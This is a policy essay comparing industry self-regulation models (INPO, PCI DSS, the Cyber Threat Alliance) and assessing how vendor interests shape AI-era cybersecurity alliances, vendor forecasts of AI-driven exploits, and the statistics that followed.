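### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

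American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. In 2010, INPO was sending teams of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks analysing data and writing its report. Once a year, INPO's president showed the chief executives of all 26 utilities one another's grades in private, and any chief executive whose plant had the second-worst grade had to explain it on the spot.

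Plants with poor grades also paid more for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums to plants with the best ones. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage.

But INPO also needed the regulator. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. Inspections and pressure from other utilities did not get the owner to respond in a way that satisfied the inspectors, and their concerns eventually prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut the plant. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

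The nuclear industry's safety record improved after 1979, with emergency shutdowns becoming much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group. Operators were also gaining experience, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants.

INPO is now finding it hard to recruit newcomers. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April. Meanwhile, the NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to inspect plants less often. If the regulator withdraws because self-regulation works, it could weaken the oversight that helped make it work.

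### Payment cards: a standard in every contract

The card companies instead used contracts to impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A shop that accepts cards signs a contract with a bank, which has its own contract with the card brands, and the shop has to follow the standard even if it hasn't joined any industry group. Businesses that don't comply reportedly face penalties of $5,000 to $100,000 a month (Park and Hastings, *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, 2025). The council that publishes the standard plays no part in enforcing it, as it explained in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

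The contracts extend the standard to a very large number of businesses, but many do not fully comply. Verizon's surveys put full compliance at 55.4% in 2016 and 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The rate was 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, though Park and Hastings think the last drop was temporary because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. A company that misses even one requirement does not count as fully compliant. The figures cannot show how well businesses would protect card data without the standard.

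Park and Hastings blame the banks' position, since a bank that punishes a shop harshly may lose a customer, and they recommend an independent supervisor. They also argue that laws with larger fines achieve better compliance, but their comparison does not support this because their figures for two EU laws do not measure how many companies comply. The figure for the EU's data protection law comes from the number of fines, and the figure for NIS 2 is a forecast of how many countries would pass it into national law.

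*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that government intervention is unlikely to improve on the contracts among shoppers, shops and banks, because they all choose to use cards in a competitive market. This argument is more convincing for card fraud than for attacks on a water plant, because shoppers can pay another way but a town's residents cannot easily switch water suppliers.

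### Which features the new alliances have

INPO combined expert inspections with penalties that its members took seriously. The card industry has penalties, but it relies on banks that have a reason to be lenient. Responsible Care in the 1990s had neither outside inspections nor penalties in practice. Andrew King similarly found, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising their rules.

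Outside checks may not be enough by themselves. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

None of the security alliances combines inspections with penalties, but some have part of the combination:

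- Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw a model from a member. They use this power against misuse, but could also make access depend on reporting how many flaws a member has fixed.
- The ACI brings chief executives together, as INPO does, but has announced no inspections or grades.
- QuiltWorks includes insurers, which could charge careless clients more.
- The proposed SAFE exchange would set deadlines for reporting AI incidents.
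- Anthropic's public ledger lets outsiders such as Garrity check its progress on open-source flaws, which is more than the other developers and vendors offer.

Copying INPO would be difficult. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised objections to a version of it for oil drilling that apply equally to security companies. Competing firms worry more than regulated utilities do about antitrust law and revealing trade secrets. Nuclear utilities also believed that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. But a break-in at one bank does not make people give up on banks, and a security vendor may even win customers when a rival's product fails.

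Cost is another obstacle. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million per site. A water plant would need a much simpler inspection, but there are 45,000 small water systems to visit. Inspecting the makers of the control panels would be cheaper because there are far fewer of them, and the Cyber Resilience Act takes roughly this approach.

### Mixed arrangements

Governments can also turn industry standards into law, but companies may then write weak rules for themselves. For years, the US Interior Department adopted safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. Before the blowout, there were no meaningful federal rules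 on testing the cement that seals a well.

A bill in Congress would try something similar for water. An independent, non-governmental organisation would write minimum cybersecurity requirements under EPA oversight. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) supports the bill and has separately called for nationwide minimum requirements. Industries rarely ask for rules, although AWWA wants water professionals to help shape them. The oil industry's experience suggests that the EPA would need the power and the experts to replace a weak draft with its own, as the European Commission can under the Cyber Resilience Act.

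Purchasing rules work much like the card industry's contracts. A state that buys control panels for hundreds of utilities could require ten years of patches and a deadline for fixing serious flaws, even without general authority over manufacturers. A town that buys a single panel lacks that bargaining power. Purchasing rules would also not cover equipment already in use unless the buyer renegotiated the support contract.

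Insurers could set conditions too, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. That insurer covers a small number of similar plants and can see detailed inspection grades. A cyber insurer would need an equally reliable source of information. The QuiltWorks insurers get their information through a vendor, not from independent inspectors. Insurers' conditions also would not apply to a utility that buys no cyber insurance.

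### Should governments let industry go first?

Supporters of acting through industry can point out that companies already have the models, the engineers and much of the code. Vendors were offering services within weeks of the Mythos announcement, while NIST's profile was still a draft. Governments struggle to hire experts at public salaries, whereas INPO matches nuclear industry pay. Detailed rules could become outdated while officials write them. Officials can also do harm by acting quickly, as the June export order showed.

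Rules also cannot provide utilities with staff. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for water, argued after the summer attacks that utilities needed resources. Fining Braham for missing a patch would leave it with less money to install the patch.

Opponents can reply that small utilities have had two decades to improve voluntarily. Efforts to require minimum standards failed repeatedly in that time, partly because lawmakers did not want to burden the smallest systems. Attackers then got in through basic weaknesses. About 80% of American water systems still lack basic security practices, according to Kramer and colleagues.

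A voluntary programme can also make it easier for a government to put off a rule. The spill commission cites electric utilities, which opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants and offered a voluntary plan. The EPA held off on regulating, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. In finance, a regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme from 2004. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

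These examples do not show that alliances will fail, since the commission chose them as warnings and also praised INPO, but they do suggest that governments should write rules for the companies that make the products without waiting for alliances to prove themselves. Capito's objection is mainly about rules for utilities, and a bill from two Democratic senators is meant to address it. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems* reports that the Water Cyber Shield Act would let the EPA order utilities to fix serious weaknesses, with more flexibility for small utilities and an extra $300 million a year for improvements. The senators introduced it on 10 August, and it is not yet law.

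## How vendors' interests shape the agenda

Until governments write such rules, the companies that run the alliances largely decide which threats defenders prepare for, and many of them also sell the remedies. Profit alone doesn't prove that vendors' interests drive an alliance's agenda, since a company can sell exactly what its customers need. The test is whether the alliance would have chosen the same priorities if its sponsors sold something else.

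### Five tests

Nobody can run that experiment, but outsiders can usually answer five questions that come close to it:

- Who chose the problem: the organisations that suffer attacks, or the companies that sell protection?
- Is the recommended remedy the sponsor's own product, or could a rival or the client's own staff supply it?
- Who measures success, and do they count repairs or only findings and sales meetings?
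- Can non-members use the results without paying?
- Have the sponsors ever endorsed something that costs or embarrasses them?

An alliance can still be useful when vendors choose which problems it works on, because they often notice a problem before their customers do. The greater risk is a sponsor that both sells the remedy and measures the results, because nobody else may notice when the remedy fails.

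| Alliance | Who picks the problem | Is the remedy a sponsor's product? | Who measures success | Free to non-members | Endorsed against interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Alliance, QuiltWorks | The vendor | Largely | The vendor | No | Arora's remarks on false positives |
| Glasswing | Anthropic | Partly | Anthropic, with outside firms and a public ledger | Patches to shared software | Admits its reports strain maintainers |
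| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Partly | OpenAI | Patches to shared software | Admits it underestimated its models |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia at first | Often, since open models need chips | Nobody yet | Tools are | SAFE, if members adopt it |
| CoSAI | Sponsors | Rarely | Nobody | Papers are | Criticises a protocol that Anthropic developed |
| ISACs | Members, mostly targets of attacks | Rarely | Nobody in public | Some bulletins are | Members report attacks on themselves |
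| ACI | Chief executives, mostly of buyers | Rarely | Nobody | Guidance is | Warns that upgrades can cause outages |

The two vendor-led consulting alliances do worst because their sponsors choose the problem, supply much of the remedy and publish the results. The sponsors' executives have also told investors how engagements lead to sales. Glasswing does better, mainly because Anthropic publishes enough for outsiders to dispute its counts.

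CoSAI's bias is harder to see. Its advice rarely promotes a product, but it concentrates on making AI systems safe to use, and many of its sponsors sell AI systems. Maintainers overwhelmed by vulnerability reports might have chosen a different subject. Many of the ACI's members, by contrast, would have to pay for what it recommends.

Almost every alliance measures poorly, whoever runs it. The ACI's banks and power companies have no product to promote, yet they don't publish repair times either. So vendors' interests can't explain all of the missing data, and fear of embarrassment or lawsuits probably explains some of it.

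### The AI Proving Grounds Consortium

On 3 June 2026, five security firms formed a group to promote the testing of AI agents that do security work, such as investigating alerts. They want companies to test these agents and human staff in realistic simulated attacks before relying on them. Dropzone AI's *Leading Cybersecurity Software Companies Launch AI Proving Grounds Consortium* (2026) names the founders and describes what each sells.

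| Founder | What it sells |
|---|---|
| SimSpace | Simulated networks for training and testing |
| SCYTHE | Simulated attacks that test a company's defences |
| Dropzone AI | AI agents that investigate security alerts |
| Sondera | Software that limits what AI agents may do |
| Corelight | Network monitoring and the data it produces |

SimSpace's chief executive, Peter Lee, was the consortium's main organiser. SimSpace, one of the founders, already used the consortium's name, "the AI Proving Grounds", for a product it sells.

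The evidence for the problem also comes from SimSpace. The consortium's launch announcement says that nearly 80% of security leaders are highly confident in their AI defences, while measured readiness can be as low as 30% before repeated exercises. The confidence figure comes from Gatepoint Research's survey of 93 senior staff, mostly at large companies, between December 2025 and March 2026. The readiness figure is SimSpace's proprietary score for how much simulated attack activity a team detects, investigates and handles correctly.

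The two figures measure different things. SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) takes its scores from exercises with SimSpace's customers, and nothing indicates that the survey's respondents took part in them. A bank's security chief could be justifiably confident while an inexperienced team elsewhere scored 30%. New teams typically score between 25 and 50%, so 30% is near the bottom of their range.

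SimSpace reports that teams reach 60 to 80% or more after repeated exercises. Some of that gain could come from getting used to the simulator. The document also contradicts itself about how many teams can consistently measure how fast they detect and respond to attacks. Its summary puts the share that cannot at 20%, but a later page puts the share that can at under 20%. SimSpace's "most critical" recommendation is to invest in AI Proving Grounds.

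The consortium's central advice to test AI agents in simulations is still sensible, because an agent that wrongly dismisses an alert could hide a break-in. SimSpace also reports that a team's performance falls by 10 to 20% when it first adopts a new tool or AI agent. This finding could hurt sales for Dropzone, which sells such agents, but it also gives companies a reason to buy more exercises from SimSpace.

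Dropzone's chief executive, Edward Wu, hopes the group will help establish benchmarks and standards. If it does, the founders will help write the tests for their own products. Other groups that measure AI have a wider membership. MLCommons' *Our Members* describes a benchmark consortium of more than 125 organisations and researchers that is open to academics, non-profits and governments. NIST runs a consortium on measuring AI whose members, which sign a research agreement with the agency, include Anthropic, Boeing, a medical college and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research.

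The AI Proving Grounds Consortium provides its charter on request. Its first activity was a 90-minute online event, and it does not appear to have published a benchmark or test results by early December.

### The window of three to five months

Palo Alto Networks warned that defenders had only a few months. Because the warning had a deadline, it is a good test of how a vendor's forecast holds up. Lee Klarich, the company's head of products and technology, gave two versions of the warning.

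On 17 April, in Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), Klarich predicted that models with deep cyber abilities would be "commonplace" within six months. Klarich introduced Unit 42's Frontier AI Defense service in the same post. In a 13 May update, Klarich estimated that organisations had three to five months before "AI-driven exploits start to become the new norm".

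Six months from 17 April and five months from 13 May both end in mid-October, although the second version sounds much more urgent. The more important change was that Klarich's forecast shifted from which models people could obtain to what attackers would do with them.

Klarich explained the timing in a webcast for state and local governments, saying that three to five months is "generally how long it takes other models to catch up" with the leading developers, according to Government Technology's *New Generation of AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Is Looming*. AISI later gave a similar estimate of four to seven months. But a lag between models is weak evidence of how soon criminals will adopt them, and the May post contained no data on adoption. Other firms gave different estimates, such as the 12 to 18 months in *The Defender's Window* from LRQA, a British assurance company.

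In the May post, Klarich advised organisations to scan their code with AI models and patch faster, which they can do without Palo Alto. Klarich also called for security software on every machine and a single platform instead of separate products, and described technology from Koi, a company Palo Alto had just bought, as "now a necessity". The remedies did not include hiring more people to make repairs or paying open-source maintainers. The April post had described "mostly protected" organisations as "effectively unprotected", a standard by which almost any customer needs to buy more.

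Palo Alto Networks also used the deadline to promote its alliance. On the day of the May update, it cited the window and a "ticking clock" when it announced eight new consulting partners. In the same announcement, it gave the time between an attacker's first access and the theft of data as 39 seconds, without a source. That is probably the fastest case on record, not a typical one.

Klarich's post did disclose that Palo Alto had scanned more than 130 of its own products with frontier models and published 26 CVEs that month, when it typically publishes fewer than five. It had patches available for all of them, and no attacker was known to be exploiting them. Few security companies want to announce a record number of vulnerabilities in their own products, although the announcement also showed that the scanning worked.

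### What happened when the window closed

The April forecast came true in August with the release of GLM 5.3, which roughly matched Mythos at writing exploits.

On 26 August, Unit 42 told journalists that the attacks were arriving too. Sam Rubin, who runs its consulting business, said an intruder had used AI to exploit 50 vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in one organisation within ten hours. Cybersecurity Dive reported Rubin's estimate that this would have taken people two weeks, while CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers* gave at least ten days. CyberScoop also reported that Unit 42 had expected attackers to have these abilities within a year of April. The company's April post had predicted six months, so the threat arrived roughly on schedule rather than early.

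A day before the briefing, Unit 42 had published a much calmer study, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026). It examined 405 malicious programs that used AI in some way, only 12 of which had appeared on computers protected by Palo Alto's main security software. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' samples. The study found that existing defences caught such programs in the same way as ordinary malware.

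Both accounts can be right, because an AI agent can break in using ordinary tools and leave no unusual program behind. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described several such campaigns in November. A count of AI-enabled malware would miss them. Both accounts also suit Palo Alto, since one gives customers a reason to worry and the other reassures them that its products work.

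Figures from other companies show more exploitation, but no general shift to AI-driven attacks:

| Source of the data | Period | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 exploited flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |
| Rapid7 | April to June 2026 | 40 newly exploited serious flaws |
| Rapid7 | July to September 2026 | 43 newly exploited serious flaws; AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked |

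Google's count averages nearly 18 flaws a month, up from fewer than 11 in 2025. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers raised the possibility that AI was helping attackers turn published patches into exploits. Rapid7, which sells software for finding and ranking vulnerabilities, saw almost no change between the two quarters. Its head of threat intelligence, Christiaan Beek, concluded that the explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized", according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

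Google's data stop in August and Rapid7's in September, before the end of the forecast window in mid-October. They are enough to reject the idea that AI-driven exploits were already normal by then, but not to rule out a rise soon afterwards. Klarich's phrase "start to become the new norm" also makes the forecast hard to disprove, since a single confirmed attack could count as a start.

The first recorded attempt to exploit the PHP flaws came on 17 October, four days after the five months ended. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) accurately summarised the case as "AI-discovered weaknesses now being actively weaponised", but this describes how defenders found the flaws and does not show that the attackers used AI.

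### A group of rivals that must share

The Cyber Threat Alliance shows that security vendors can accept rules that require some sacrifice. Its founders, Fortinet, Intel Security, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, competed for the same customers. In February 2017 they turned their informal arrangement into a non-profit and added Check Point and Cisco, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Check Point, Cisco Join Cyber Threat Alliance*. They hired Michael Daniel, who had coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House, as its first president, and he still runs it.

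Members have to contribute intelligence about attacks as well as money. SOCRadar, a security firm that joined later, says it must share a minimum amount every week through the alliance's platform. The rule counters vendors' temptation to read their rivals' data while withholding their own, since exclusive information helps them win customers. If every vendor withheld its data, the platform would be empty.

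The remedy in this case is pooled data, which each member can build into its own product. Because no member's product becomes the standard remedy, the group has little reason to exaggerate one kind of threat.

In other respects the Cyber Threat Alliance looks more like the newer groups. The Hans India (2017) reported that its first board consisted of leaders from the six vendors, with no seats for customers. The membership terms quoted in a forum discussion, *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, base fees on revenue and exclude members on the cheaper tier from the board. The shared data mainly protect the members' customers, so a town that buys from none of them benefits little.

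In *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, Palo Alto Networks, one of the founders, acknowledged that security veterans tend to dismiss a new alliance as marketing that is "long on promises, short on results". A weekly quota is a good answer to the complaint about promises, but it measures only how much members contribute. Answering the complaint about results requires evidence that sharing stopped attacks.

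### What research finds about committees and regulators

Companies can also shape an agenda by taking part in the committees that write standards. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards and works by consensus. The study used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each committee was, and compared proposed standards with informational documents. The time it took to finish a standard increased between 1993 and 2003, which Simcoe linked to conflicts between companies as the internet became a business.

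The study suggests that rival vendors on the same committee tend to block each other, and that no single company takes control. This finding may also help explain CoSAI's speed. CoSAI's papers are not binding, so its sponsors have less to fight over than they would in a formal standard.

Regulatory capture is a different danger, in which a public agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters had asked for with the changes agencies made between the draft and the final rule. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit businesses, but not to suit other commenters.

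This does not prove the agencies acted improperly, since businesses may have sent better technical arguments. But an open comment period does not guarantee equal influence, whether on NIST's Cyber AI Profile or the standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

Agencies also depend on developers for access to the models they want to assess. ENISA needed five months to obtain Mythos 5, and Anthropic decided which version it received. An agency in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

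### The case for letting vendors lead

Vendors have people and data that almost nobody else has. The PHP project, with one full-time employee, could not have protected most of the web by itself in October. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) lists ten companies that worked with the security firm Wiz and PHP's developers on detection tools, advice and temporary protections. The companies, which included competitors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, cooperated without a formal alliance.

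Commercial motives also encourage vendors to act quickly. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Cloudflare switched on firewall rules against the PHP flaws about nine hours before the flaws were published, and included customers on its free plan. Cloudflare presumably hopes that some of them will pay one day, but the rules protected small websites just as well whatever its motive.

A vendor's warning can be true even if the vendor benefits from it. The Five Eyes cyber agencies sell no security products, and their June statement also gave organisations months rather than years. AISI based its estimate of how far open-weight models lag on its own tests. Independent evidence also supported Palo Alto's claim about the spread of capable models, but the company's weaker claim, about how quickly attackers would use them, needed separate evidence.

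People who criticise the alarm often also have something to sell. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, and treated this as a strong sign that AI discovery had not led to a wave of attacks. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on which flaws attackers are using, and the page promoting the report warns readers about relying on the US government's free list alone.

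Garrity's percentage is also less reassuring when compared with the ratio for all vulnerabilities in the same six months, which was 1.4%. Attackers used flaws found by AI about as often as any others. The two ratios may not be exactly comparable, because some flaws that attackers first used in 2026 were older. Google found that AI-discovered flaws were more serious on average. Half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest, though Google attributed much of the difference to where researchers pointed their tools.

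Rapid7's message that defenders should look at which flaws attackers can really use also suits a company that sells ranking software. But the companies' claims don't all deserve the same skepticism. Rapid7 and VulnCheck published counts that another firm could contradict, and Google's figures partly do contradict them, while Palo Alto's 39-second figure can't be checked in this way.

### Safeguards

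Four arrangements have limited vendors' influence in practice, though the evidence for some is thin.

A charter helps when it imposes duties. The Cyber Threat Alliance's weekly minimum makes rivals contribute something they would rather keep, and CoSAI's rules stop any company from holding two votes on its board. The Open Secure AI Alliance has yet to publish a charter. The AI Proving Grounds Consortium has one, but companies have to ask for it, so outsiders can't easily use it to hold the founders to their commitments.

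Seats for non-vendors matter most when they come with power over money or approval. Buyers dominate the ACI, and its guidance warned about outages, a risk suppliers have little reason to raise. The Water Watch Center gives buyers more control, because the utilities' own association hires the security firms. A few outside seats on a technical committee, such as CoSAI's, have less effect because sponsors still hold almost all the votes.

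Published data has the best record as a check on companies' claims. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because factories had to report their emissions to the government, whether or not they belonged to the industry's programme. Because Anthropic published its ledger, Garrity was able to notice that the ledger's count of fixes did not match the dashboard. Vendors that publish voluntarily can stop whenever the figures become embarrassing, so a buyer or regulator that wants a vendor's repair times should require them in a contract or a rule.

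Declaring interests openly is the cheapest safeguard. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure machines and runs decoy computers called honeypots to record attacks, publishes what its sponsors get for their money. In its 2022 price list, sponsors that paid at least $250,000 received ten votes on which kinds of honeypot to run, and those that paid at least $10,000 received one. At those minimums, smaller sponsors got more votes per dollar. Urgent operational needs took priority over the votes, and the honeypots supplied data for services offered to the public.

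A rule like this does not remove sponsors' influence, but it lets anyone who uses Shadowserver's data see how much influence a sponsor could buy. Companies in QuiltWorks or the Frontier AI Alliance could similarly tell each client what a consultancy earns from a vendor when the client buys that vendor's products. The client could then judge a recommendation to buy Falcon or a new firewall with that payment in mind.
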